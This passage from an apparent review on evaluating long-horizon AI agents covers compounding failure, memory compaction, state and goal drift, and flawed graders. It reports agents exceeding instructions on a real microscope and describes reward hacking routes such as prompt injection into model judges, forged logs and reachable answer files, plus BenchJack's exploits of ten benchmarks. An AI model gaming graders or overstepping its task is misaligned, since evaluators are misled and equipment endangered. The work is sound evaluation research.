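If every stage is required and the checkpoints lie along one path, the expected success rate is the product:

P_expected = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.52.

The agent then attempts the whole task many times with no help between stages. Say it succeeds in 30% of these runs. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

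Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed) = ln(0.523 / 0.30) ≈ 0.56.

A residual of zero means that the stage results predict the full runs correctly. Here it is positive, because the stage results predict about 1.7 times as many successes as the agent achieves. Compounding and stage difficulty account for 48 of the 70 percentage points lost, which leaves 22 to explain. An evaluator who saw only the 30% success rate might have blamed all of the failures on length.

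If the full runs can be checked at the same stage boundaries, the residual also splits into parts. Let r_i be the share of full runs that complete stage i among those that completed every earlier stage. Then

Γ = Σ ln(q_i / r_i).

Suppose the full runs match the checkpoints at every stage except the fit, where the agent succeeds 52% of the time instead of 90%. The whole residual then comes from the fit and equals ln(0.90/0.52). The problem appears at the fit but may have begun earlier. For example, the agent may have recorded good readings but labelled the columns so badly that it later fitted the wrong one.

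To identify the cause, someone still has to change one thing and repeat the comparison, for instance by clearing the agent's conversation while leaving its files alone, or by repairing the files while leaving the conversation alone. Peng and colleagues propose a method but report no results from using it. They reviewed nine earlier studies and found none that carried out the whole procedure, and they list applying it to an existing benchmark as their first item of future work.

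### How many runs it takes

An estimated residual can be far from zero by luck. If stage i has m_i independent attempts and the full task has m₀, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ (1 − q_i)/(m_i q_i) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀ P_observed).

Each term is derived the same way. The estimate of a success rate p from m attempts has variance p(1 − p)/m. Taking the logarithm of the estimate divides that variance by p², which gives (1 − p)/(mp).

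With 20 attempts at each stage and 20 full runs, the dye example has a standard error of 0.39. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.3, so the sign is uncertain. With 50 of each (300 runs in total), the standard error falls to 0.25 and the interval just excludes zero. Most benchmarks for long tasks report far fewer runs per task than this.

We learn little from near-zero success rates because p is in the denominator. If the agent completed the full task only 2% of the time, 50 runs would produce one success on average, and the standard error would be about 1. A second lucky success would halve the ratio and lower the residual by 0.69. With no successes, the residual is undefined. A benchmark on which every agent fails may still be a useful warning to people who want to deploy an agent, but it can't separate compounding from other causes of failure.

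The formula assumes independent estimates, but the same tasks supply both the stage results and the full runs. Peng and colleagues say that this makes the formula understate the uncertainty, which seems only partly right. The variance grows when the stage estimates rise and fall together, but when they move with the full-run estimate, part of the error cancels in the ratio. Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks to see how much the residual varies, which accounts for both effects.

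A prediction of overall success on a benchmark with many tasks has to multiply the stage success rates within each task, then average the results across tasks. Suppose every task has five stages, and an agent completes each stage with probability 0.9 in half the tasks and 0.5 in the other half. The correct prediction is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.5⁵, which is 31%. Averaging the stage success rates first gives 0.7, and 0.7⁵ is 17%.

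### Software agents on their own earlier work

The best data on the damage agents do to their own work come from software, where it is easy to save and restore a project. For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all with three bugs each. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three ways of managing the conversation. They also compared two starting points for each later bug. In one condition, they installed the original developers' fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent began the next one. In the other, the agent continued from its own code.

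The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the correct state and 36.5% when they started from their own. The bugs were the same in both conditions, so harder stages can't explain the gap. GPT-5.5 did better on later bugs when it started from a correct state (61%, 70% and 76% for the three positions), but its rate fell from 63% to 41% to 28% when it worked from its own code.

Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (36.9%), so the damage seems to be mostly in the code rather than in the conversation history. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to one shared file, omissions in earlier fixes outnumbered excessive edits by about nine to one. In a chain of bugs from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers' fix for an earlier bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later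 test then failed even though the agent's edit for the later bug was correct.

Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same agent had solved when it started from the correct state. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because an agent can solve a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next.

The result is different when we measure whether agents complete a whole chain. Agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from a correct state, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own code. The 20.0% is an estimate of the expected success rate in Peng and colleagues' sense, so the residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16. By the formula above, one model's 100 chains give a standard error near 0.3, so a residual this small would not be believable without averaging over many models and settings.

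A 38% relative drop per bug is compatible with a residual of 0.16 because the two measure different things. The residual compares stage success only when every earlier stage succeeded. Most of the drop in ChainSWE comes from chains the agent had already failed, where a bad first fix spoils the second. Someone who needs a complete, correct analysis has already lost it at the first mistake, so a better second stage doesn't help. For someone maintaining a codebase, the per-bug drop is the relevant number because each working fix has value.

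ChainSWE also shows how much the averaging matters. Multiplying GPT-5.5's average success rates at the three positions predicts that it will complete 33% of chains. It completed 22.7% when working from its own code, which leaves a residual of 0.37. But counting chains directly gives an expected rate of 23.7%, and a residual of only 0.04. The two predictions probably differ because of how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They kept those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved more than half the bugs from a correct state, so a three-bug chain could be included even if Qwen3.7-Max failed to solve one of its bugs.

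*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap on bigger pieces of work. Its 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development, come from seven open-source projects. Agents score around 80% or higher when they start each milestone from the developers' own code, but the best score in continuous work is 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands scaffold. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

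These scores should not be put into the product formula, because they are not success rates. Each is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of *recall* (R), the share of required new tests that now pass, and *precision* (P), which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. An average milestone has 17 new tests and about 6,200 old ones. An agent that completes the new feature but breaks 17 old tests, or 0.3% of them, has a recall of 100%, a precision of about 51% and a score of 68%. Under the strict criterion, which requires every test to pass, the best agent (Gemini 3 Pro) completed only 13.37% of milestones in continuous work.

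A pass rate would hide the difference between the two parts. As the work went on, recall kept rising almost steadily while precision levelled off. The agents could still write new features late in a project, but they were adding them to code with more and more broken parts. Deng and colleagues tracked individual tests after they broke and found that Opus 4.6 sometimes fixed the failures later, though inherited failures made up a growing share of the record towards the end.

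### Changing the length on purpose

Another approach is to lengthen tasks deliberately and see how performance declines. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeating a failed click fifty times doesn't make the task longer. The paper lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several independent tasks. It tests GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

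Success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, very early on websites and later on operating systems and databases. If every stage were equally reliable, the largest losses would come at the start (80%, 64%, 51%, 41%), so compounding alone is a poor fit. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the added steps were as easy as the original ones. The sharp drop could come when agents' own history starts to hurt their performance, or just when the added steps include something hard.

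In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the length of the text. The study tested nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on synthetic tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric decline, rᴴ, best fitted the success rate, where r is the reliability of one step and H is the number of steps. In the others, the success rate dropped sharply. For example, on a task that requires following a hidden chain of links, GPT-4o-mini always succeeded at four links but only 20% of the time at eight. If the model's reliability per link were constant, a 20% success rate at eight links would imply about 45% at four.

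To test whether context length matters, Mittal gave the model the same operations in different ways. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 when the model received its full history, by 0.69 when it received a shortened history, and by 0.40 when it received all the operations in one message. Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps rather than the length of the context.

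The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Shortening the history also removed the models' record of their own reasoning, as Mittal acknowledges, so the steeper decline may show only that the models needed that record. Average accuracy per step also fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which is inconsistent with a constant r. Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are harder to accept, because they use an average r of 0.61 to project 42% success over eight steps, when 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging over very different models and tasks could produce a figure like 42%, but then 0.61 could not be used to predict success for any particular model or task.

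A cleaner way to test whether a model's history harms its later work is to change what the history contains while keeping its length fixed. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that compared models at the same turn of a synthetic task, with earlier outputs in the same format but with more or fewer errors. Models were more accurate afterwards when their histories contained fewer errors. So past mistakes can cause new ones, but the experiment didn't measure how large the effect is in real scientific work.

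Longer workflows do not always fail more often. *AgentOrch* (2026) compares agents that call tools one at a time, reading each result, with agents that write out the whole workflow in advance. The step-by-step agents succeeded 45% to 47% of the time, whether a workflow had one or two tool calls or at least six. The agents that planned in advance succeeded on 18.8% of the shorter workflows and 8.3% of the longer ones. The number of calls was evidently a poor measure of difficulty for the step-by-step agents, perhaps because feedback let them correct mistakes or because the extra calls were easy.

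### Checkpoints for a scientific workflow

At least one science benchmark makes this comparison. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) scores research agents both on a full project, from literature review to paper, and on separate stages that do not inherit the agent's earlier errors. In the full projects, nine systems averaged 60.9 for design and planning but only 42.2 for carrying out experiments. When three scaffolds started the experimental stage without their own earlier errors, their scores rose by 19.5, 31.4 and 18.9 points, so a good part of the stage's apparent difficulty came from those errors. These are again graded scores, so the q_i can't be calculated from them.

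A proper scientific equivalent of ChainSWE would need states that can be saved and restored. This is easy with data files and possible in a simulated laboratory that keeps session records, as Wan and Zhu's does. It is much harder at a real bench, where each restart of the dye task would need a fresh sample that behaves like the last one. The checkpoint must also leave the agent with a realistic remaining budget. An agent that starts at the curve fit with a full supply of dye can repeat a doubtful measurement, which it might not be able to do if it had used dye in the earlier steps.

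Each stage also needs a test of whether its result is good enough for the next one, because scientific errors can be too small to notice where they arise. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from its seven-stage workflows. A numerical solver for an epidemic model ran with too loose a tolerance, which the workflow's rules had left open. Its output was accepted as valid at that stage but counted as wrong later in the workflow. In a residual calculation, such an error would make the early stage look reliable and the later stage's failure look like an effect of history.

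Even a well-made checkpoint can give the agent a hint. If it includes an instruction to measure the blank, the agent learns that a blank is needed. If the agent never thinks of this in one of every seven full runs, the omission adds ln(7/6), or about 0.15, to the residual, even though earlier work hasn't made any stage harder. Peng and colleagues suggest testing agents both with the stage's goal stated and with only the overall goal, which would at least show how large this effect is.

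A more awkward problem is that the agent may choose a defensible analysis other than the one used to make the checkpoints. If it leaves the background free in the fit, it needs no blank, so it would fail the blank stage and still get the right rate constant. If it is then given a checkpoint with a straight-line fit, the uncertainty stage tests it on an analysis it would never have made. Multiplying the stage results then describes a run that no agent would carry out. Evaluators could instead prepare checkpoints for each reasonable route or model the possible transitions between them, but both take much more work.

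The product also doesn't account for recovery. An agent may notice a misfit in the curve and trace it to a bubble it missed two stages earlier, so it can fail a stage and still complete the task. In SciAgentGym, Claude Sonnet 4 followed an error with a correct action 57% of the time at steps six and seven, 9% at steps eight and nine, and 63% at steps ten to twelve. Recovery can make full runs succeed more often than the product predicts, which makes the residual negative. It can also offset damage, so a residual near zero could mean that history does no harm, or that it does a lot of harm which the agent mostly repairs.

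Peng and colleagues accept that different reasonable checkpoints could give residuals of opposite sign, so they recommend declaring several in advance and drawing a conclusion only if the sign agrees across all of them. They also say that their case would be much weaker if the residual added nothing to existing comparisons between a correct state and the agent's own. The ChainSWE figures are some evidence that it does add something, because from the per-bug gap alone one would expect far more harm to complete chains than the agents suffered.

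## Forgetting, outdated information and drift from the goal

An agent's own history can harm its later work in several ways, and a falling success rate doesn't show which one occurred. Suppose that in a new version of the dye task, the agent measures a blank of 0.10 and starts recording, but the spectrometer resets its zero fifty seconds into the reaction. A line in the spectrometer's log gives the new blank as 0.16. The agent must still use the old blank for readings taken before the reset, but the new one for later readings.

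The scaffold may drop the new blank when it shortens the conversation to make room. The line recording it may still be in the model's context, but the agent may never find it among thousands of other log lines. Or the agent may have both values available and still subtract the old one, 0.10, from the late readings. This is *state drift*, which means acting on an outdated version of a fact although the current version is available. After many rounds of fitting, the agent may also be trying to make the curve look smooth instead of measuring k. This is *goal drift*, a gradual departure from the objective or the rules given at the start.

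The first three failures can all produce the same wrong number. If the agent uses the readings at 0 and 100 seconds (1.10 and 0.295) and subtracts the old blank from both, it gets k = ln(1.00/0.195)/100 = 0.0163, which is 18% too low. Grading only this number doesn't show whether the agent needs better summaries, better search or more care with revisions.

### Facts lost in compression

When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can take in, most scaffolds replace it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction hurts agents' performance. They took 200 tasks in web search, software engineering and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted each one a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth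 of its length. The original agent (Claude Opus 4.8, or GPT-5.5 for office work) continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had used.

It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Chance and a budget with no slack probably explain some of this fall.

The effect depended on where the agent kept its progress. In web search, where the evidence is mostly in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% as the interruption came later. In software engineering, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1% because more of the work was already in the code. Even with no history or summary, the agent succeeded 71.9% of the time when it continued from code that was three quarters finished, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original code. In the dye task, readings saved to a file would also survive compaction, but the agent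 would still know that the zero had moved only if it had written that down or could find the log line again.

A summary can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) classifies 29 such failures, and in 15 of them the summary had changed the meaning of the task. One user wanted to send a friend only the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title. Chen and colleagues found that summaries sometimes turned tentative evidence into conclusions, and that agents then tended to stop early. According to *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), compression can also make agents worse at following the required output format. A benchmark that rejects a malformed results file would then record a formatting problem as a scientific failure.

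Many benchmarks do not show these losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which agents rebuild a command-line program from its behaviour. The prompt forbids the agent from copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and about two were missing after the tenth.

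This had little effect on the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the scaffold compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with early compaction when reproducing research papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Salle and colleagues explain that the goal in such benchmarks never changes and the agent's work is on disk, so it can recover most of what it loses by rereading its files. The rules, however, are only in the conversation. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

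The experiments covered only two programs and three research papers, with two runs per setting. An agent that forgets a rule also does not necessarily break it. But a laboratory has many rules of this kind, such as leaving the reference sample alone, and a grader that reads only the results file would not detect that the agent had forgotten one.

### Facts that are present but hard to find

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read long records of tool use. The records come from automatically generated guessing games, in which a player searches for a hidden item and learns which attributes of each guess were right. Models then answer questions about the games. The games are not laboratory work, but their records resemble instrument logs because they are long, structured and written by machines.

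They produced the records in two formats. In one, the search tool returns a short, filtered list, so a record of a given length has many turns. In the other, it returns the complete list, so a record of the same length has fewer, much longer turns. The results below are for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that others have long surpassed, on records of about 128,000 tokens.

| Format | What the question is about | Tokens needed to assemble the evidence | Accuracy |
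|---|---|---|---|
| Few long turns | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Many short turns | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many short turns | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few long turns | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

The total length is the same in every row, so length alone can't explain the differences. Accuracy falls as the model has to go through more text to assemble the evidence. Four rows are too few to establish a rule, and the questions differ too, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that a benchmark can make a revised calibration much harder to use just by putting it inside a large block of instrument output.

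Prior knowledge also helped the models. The items were Pokémon, and when Fang and colleagues replaced all names and attributes with codes, GPT-4.1's accuracy at combining every clue fell from roughly 30–40% to nearly zero.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a ledger of 400 records, shown one at a time. At each step the model had to add two numbers, keep a running count and flag any code it had seen before. All earlier records stayed in its context. Over 20 runs it never lost count, but late in the runs it missed 20 of 80 codes that had first appeared 150 steps earlier. It also flagged 39 new codes as repeats in the second half of the runs, compared with one in the first half.

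Serval also changed one of Qwen3-8B's past answers so that the count was 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When an accurate reminder of the count came before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. An agent that has written "blank = 0.10" in its notes many times may well keep using that value in the same way, although Qwen3-8B ran without extended reasoning and a stronger agent might check it.

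### State drift when nothing is missing

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, tried to separate state drift from other errors. They check each failure for other explanations in a fixed order. If the right fact was not in the context, it is a retrieval failure. If the fact was there, the agent may have misunderstood the question, given the right answer in the wrong format, answered when it should have declined, or used the current value but reasoned badly. They count a failure as drift only if none of these explanations fits and the answer matches an outdated or incomplete version of a fact that still applied. They then try to reclassify every candidate in a second pass, and drop cases they cannot assign.

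To rule out retrieval failures, they used a version of LongMemEval, a memory test for chat assistants, that puts all the necessary evidence in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two model judges both classified 16 of the 36 failures (44%, 95% interval 30% to 60%) as drift. This was the largest category of failure, but only 5% of all questions.

The judges often disagreed. DeepSeek-V4 labelled 23 of the failures as drift and GPT-4o labelled 20, and they gave the same verdict on 25 of the 36, or 69.4%. Two judges who handed out that many labels at random would agree 51.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

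κ = (0.694 − 0.515)/(1 − 0.515) = 0.37.

Two passes by DeepSeek-V4 had an agreement score of 0.67, so a judge's consistency with itself makes the label look more reliable than it is. Two people also examined 12 failures, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed about them. One person labelled one failure as drift and the other labelled three, while the model judge had labelled six. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds.

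Their definition is also wider than the one used here, because it includes incomplete versions of a fact. In one of the 16 cases, a user mentions a 5-gallon fish tank, talks at length about a 20-gallon one and refers once to a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. Asked how many tanks there are, including the child's, the model answers two. It missed a tank, but no newer fact had replaced an older one. Ten of the 16 cases came from questions that draw on several conversations, and only two came from questions about updated facts. The model may have used an old value instead of a newer one in far fewer than 16 cases.

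### Tasks in which the outdated answer differs

Judges who look at a finished failure also struggle to explain why the agent used the wrong value, and their agreement on this was close to chance. Fan and colleagues therefore designed StateMemBench around the mistakes agents are likely to make.

Each scenario begins as a list of events, such as rules, updates, exceptions and withdrawals. A program replays all of them to compute the correct answer. Other small programs answer as careless readers would. One returns the value mentioned most often, another returns the latest value mentioned, and another repeats an old total without recalculating it. When one of these answers differs from the correct one, Fan and colleagues can use the scenario to test for that mistake. A language model then writes the events up as a conversation spread over many sessions.

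In one scenario, a user orders 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks will take 20. Later the user cuts the order to 7 a week, then asks how many packs to buy for a two-week trip. The correct answer is 14. A reply of 20 shows that the agent repeated the old total, and a reply of 17 would point to some other error. In other scenarios, the old value still holds, so an agent can't succeed by always preferring the newest mention.

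With the whole conversation in view, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the 322 questions correctly and gave the careless answer 64.0% of the time. The shorter conversations are only about 3,000 tokens long, so running out of context does not explain the errors. The low score partly reflects selection, because most scenarios were included only if Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, fell for the trap in at least three of five attempts. GPT-5.4-Nano scored highest among the models given the full conversation, at 27.7%. Results from these small models are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

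A low rate of careless answers isn't necessarily good either. With the LightMem memory system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the careless answer only 14.9% of the time, but it gave a plausible answer of any kind to only 52 of the 322 questions.

*STALE* (2026), a similar test of assistants, found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to apply the new fact. Questions that assumed the old fact was still true also misled them easily. A benchmark that only asks the agent to state the current blank would therefore be a weaker test than one that makes the agent use it.

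The dye task shows how a designer can compute the careless answers beforehand. Using the same two readings, the possible treatments of the blank give these results:

| Blank the agent subtracts | Rate constant | Within 0.019–0.021? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 early, 0.16 late (correct) | 0.0200 | yes |
| 0.10 throughout | 0.0163 | no |
| 0.16 throughout | 0.0194 | yes |
| None | 0.0132 | no |

An agent that mistakenly applies the new blank to the whole recording still passes. If the designer raises the new blank to 0.30, the same mistake gives 0.0178 and the agent fails. But if the blank only moved from 0.10 to 0.11, an agent that ignored the change would get 0.0193 and pass, so the score would not show state drift that happened not to matter.

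Some revisions cannot affect the score. For example, a correction that multiplies every reading by the same factor cancels out of k, so if the agent only has to report k, the score doesn't show whether it applied the correction. A task in which no fact changes cannot detect state drift, however long it is. To test for it, a designer needs at least one revision that changes the answer by more than the grader's tolerance, and some cases where the old value is still right.

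### Current facts that are not valid evidence

A scientific agent can remember the right, up-to-date fact and still be wrong to rely on it. In *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, Pan and Chen (2026) describe two notebooks that both report p = 0.03, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time if there were no effect. In one, the researcher had fixed the outcome and sample size in advance. In the other, the researcher looked at twenty outcomes and stopped when one crossed the 0.05 threshold. With twenty independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The second result can therefore suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

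The same problem would arise in the dye task if the agent tried twenty rules for discarding spoiled readings and reported only the result with the smallest uncertainty. That result would come from a real fit, but its stated uncertainty would be too small.

Pan and Chen's SciValidityBench has 64 task templates that cover five kinds of problem. Besides selective searching, an agent may have to notice that someone saw the results before fixing the plan, notice that two measurements with the same name measure different things, work out whether an empty entry means a failed reading or a true zero, or ignore past spending when deciding what to do next. The agent picks from a fixed set of actions, and a program computes which one is valid. Pairs of cases differ in one recorded value. If that difference reverses the right decision, a model that always chooses the cautious action gets one case right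 and the other wrong.

Pan and Chen tested whether four small open models could choose a valid action from a linked record of events. Qwen3-14B did so 79.4% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 71.9%, Mistral-7B 56.6% and Phi-3.5-mini 47.8%. The rates rose by 9.2 to 18.8 points when a program first worked out the relevant relations, such as whether the researcher fixed the plan before anyone saw the data. Some gain was expected because the program did much of the reasoning the task requires, but the result shows that many of the failures came from connecting the records.

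The histories are also short, averaging three events per case (1,920 events across 640 cases). These models made mistakes even with very little to remember, so the benchmark tests scientific judgement more than memory. In a long workflow, an agent would also have to find the relevant records.

### Drift from the goal

For goal drift, the designer has to measure how far an agent has moved from its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund in which the agent's instructions are to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions. Let G be the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that serve the competing goal and T the total budget. Drift at each step is

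½ − ½(G − M)/T.

The score is 0 when all the money goes toward the assigned goal and 1 when all of it goes toward the other goal. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, so a score near 0.5 could mean either that the agent split its money between the two goals or that it invested little or nothing.

Seven of the eight model configurations, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, drifted. But when the newer models took over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. These are models from 2025, and stronger ones may recover better. Still, in any benchmark that starts an agent partway through a task, as the horizon residual requires, the agent could inherit drift from a history written by a weaker agent.

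An agent can also appear to drift from its goal because its instructions are unclear. GPT-5-mini stuck to the goal consistently only when it was explicitly told that the goal applied to stocks already in the portfolio as well as new purchases.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides drift into two kinds. In *commitment drift*, the intention is missing from the agent's later context. In *binding drift*, the intention is still there, but the agent connects it to the wrong object. In the dye task, an agent shows commitment drift if it stops trying to measure k, and binding drift if it still tries to measure k but subtracts another sample's blank.

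Arjmandi tested the distinction in an interactive puzzle game with a scaffold that stores the agent's plan in code. The agent never abandoned the plan when it had the store, but the measured rate of abandonment was 100% without it, while the binding error stayed at zero. The distinction is useful, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Without the store, the agent never saw the plan that Arjmandi scored it against, so it was almost certain not to follow that plan. Binding errors could not appear because code decided which object each action hit. The result also comes from one game with three runs per setting, one of which gave no usable measurement. The agent completed no levels in any of the study's 52 runs.

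*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) introduces AFMBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks that agents carry out on a real atomic force microscope. The microscope runs a fine tip, mounted on a flexible arm called a cantilever, across a surface to map it. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 65%, but these models are old, so the success rates are out of date.

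The kind of misbehaviour Mandal and colleagues observed is still relevant. When told only to change the cantilever, GPT-4o also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. On another task, it captured an image and calculated the friction as instructed, then took further actions that nobody had requested. They call this *sleepwalking*, and they found it in the other models too. GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of its 300 trials. The final result was sometimes correct anyway, so a grader that checked only that result would have passed a run that endangered the instrument.

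It is less clear that these agents drifted. GPT-4o averaged only six steps per task, which left little time to forget an instruction, and it may have overstepped from the start. An evaluator could test this by giving the same restriction early in some long runs and late in others. If agents break it mainly when it was given early, forgetting or drift is the likelier explanation.

### How memory software changes the score

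In CompAct-Bench, the agent's success rate ranged from 46.0% to 68.5% when only the summariser changed. A score on a long task therefore partly measures how the scaffold handles memory.

Compaction can also raise a score. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a paper about a compaction product, reports that the product raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on software tasks with long sessions by 12.3 percentage points. Without compaction, a session fails once it outgrows the model's context. The gain disappeared under a tight time limit.

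External memory, which stores facts outside the conversation and retrieves them when needed, has a mixed record. In AgentLongBench, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B generally did better when given the whole history than when using any of four memory systems. Solving the puzzles requires every clue, and a system that retrieves only some passages will miss a few.

Fan and colleagues got better results with a prompt that makes the model write out how each relevant value has changed before it answers. On 60 StateMemBench questions, their prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a simple keyword search from 21.7% to 70.0%. But a control prompt with the same context and a similar length, without instructions about revisions, reached 48.3%, so more than half of the gain came from something other than tracking changes. On LongMemEval, which wasn't built around these traps, their prompt beat the control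 by only 1.7 points (41.7% against 40.0%).

A scaffold could also restate the current blank before every action, much as Serval did with the count. A model that would otherwise use the old value might then pass the dye task. Serval's reminders were always right because they were based on the true count. A working scaffold has to determine the current value itself, and if it picks the wrong one, it will repeat the error at every step. To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, an evaluator can compare the same model's results on the same task with its full history, with compaction and with correct reminders.

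## Flaws in the evaluation software that give points without the work

A forgotten blank or an outdated value lowers an agent's score, but flaws in the evaluation software can give it points even when the agent has measured nothing.

### The boundary between agent and grader

Suppose the dye task also requires proof that the agent measured a blank, and the grader looks for a matching entry in the spectrometer's log. The entry shows that a measurement took place only if the simulator alone can write to the log, because an agent with write access could add the entry without measuring the blank.

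The *trust boundary* separates what the agent can change from what the grader can trust without checking. The results file has to cross this boundary, which is safe as long as the grader compares it with a value the agent could not access. Problems arise when the grader relies without checking on something else the agent can change, such as a log, a test result or part of the grader's own software.

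A pass is evidence of an ability only to the extent that agents with the ability are more likely to pass than agents without it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent can measure k. Agents that can measure k pass 90% of the time, and agents that can't pass 3% of the time by guessing. If the agent passes, the chance that it can measure k is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.03), or 97%.

Now suppose the grader reads its verdict from a file that the agent can write to. If one in ten of the agents that can't measure k exploits this, that group passes 12.7% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that an agent can measure k to only 88%. If all of them exploit it, that chance is 47%, and the score is worthless. The damage therefore depends on how often agents exploit the flaw as well as on whether it exists.

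### Eight kinds of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of reward hacking, mostly from software benchmarks, and sorts their causes into eight classes, V1 to V8. The last column below gives a hypothetical example of each flaw in the dye task. Nobody has reported these flaws in a real science benchmark.

| Class | What is wrong | Invented form in the dye task |
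|---|---|---|
| V1. Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | The grader runs on the agent's machine, with curve-fitting software that the agent can alter |
| V2. Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | The agent can open a file that holds the reference result for k |
| V3. Code execution in the grader | The grader runs the agent's data as code | The grader treats the entry for k as a program instead of a number |
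| V4. Prompt injection into a model judge | The agent's text can steer the judge | The lab report contains remarks to the judge, which looks for its instructions in the same text |
| V5. Weak string matching | The grader looks for keywords | The grader searches the report for "0.020", and the report lists hundreds of values |
| V6. Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks an easier property | Any results file with a positive number in it earns credit |
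| V7. Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on a signal the agent can influence | The grader accepts a writable instrument log as proof of a blank |
| V8. Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not require | The agent has administrator rights on the simulator's computer |

These classes of flaw overlap but need different fixes. Moving the grader to another machine fixes an isolation failure, but a grader that runs the agent's data as code is vulnerable on any machine. Weak matching and gaps in the scoring logic are failures of outcome validity, and even a perfectly isolated grader can have both. For example, MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, records no score when its scoring code crashes, and a later step does not count the missing score as a failure.

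Excessive permissions make other flaws worse, though they seldom ruin a benchmark by themselves. For example, internet access does little harm unless the answers are online. NetArena, a test of managing computer networks, has 5,000 reference answers in its public code repository, so isolating the agent from the grader would not hide them from an agent with internet access.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

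Wang and colleagues used their list to build BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. BenchJack first maps the places where data from the agent reaches the grader. It then searches the code for the eight kinds of flaw, builds an exploit, and runs it through the official evaluation. The exploit may use only information and actions that an agent would have in a real run, and it may not alter the benchmark beforehand.

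In an audit of ten popular benchmarks of software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and similar work, BenchJack got a near-perfect score on nine without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes different types of task. The exploit worked on all of its database tasks but not on the rest.

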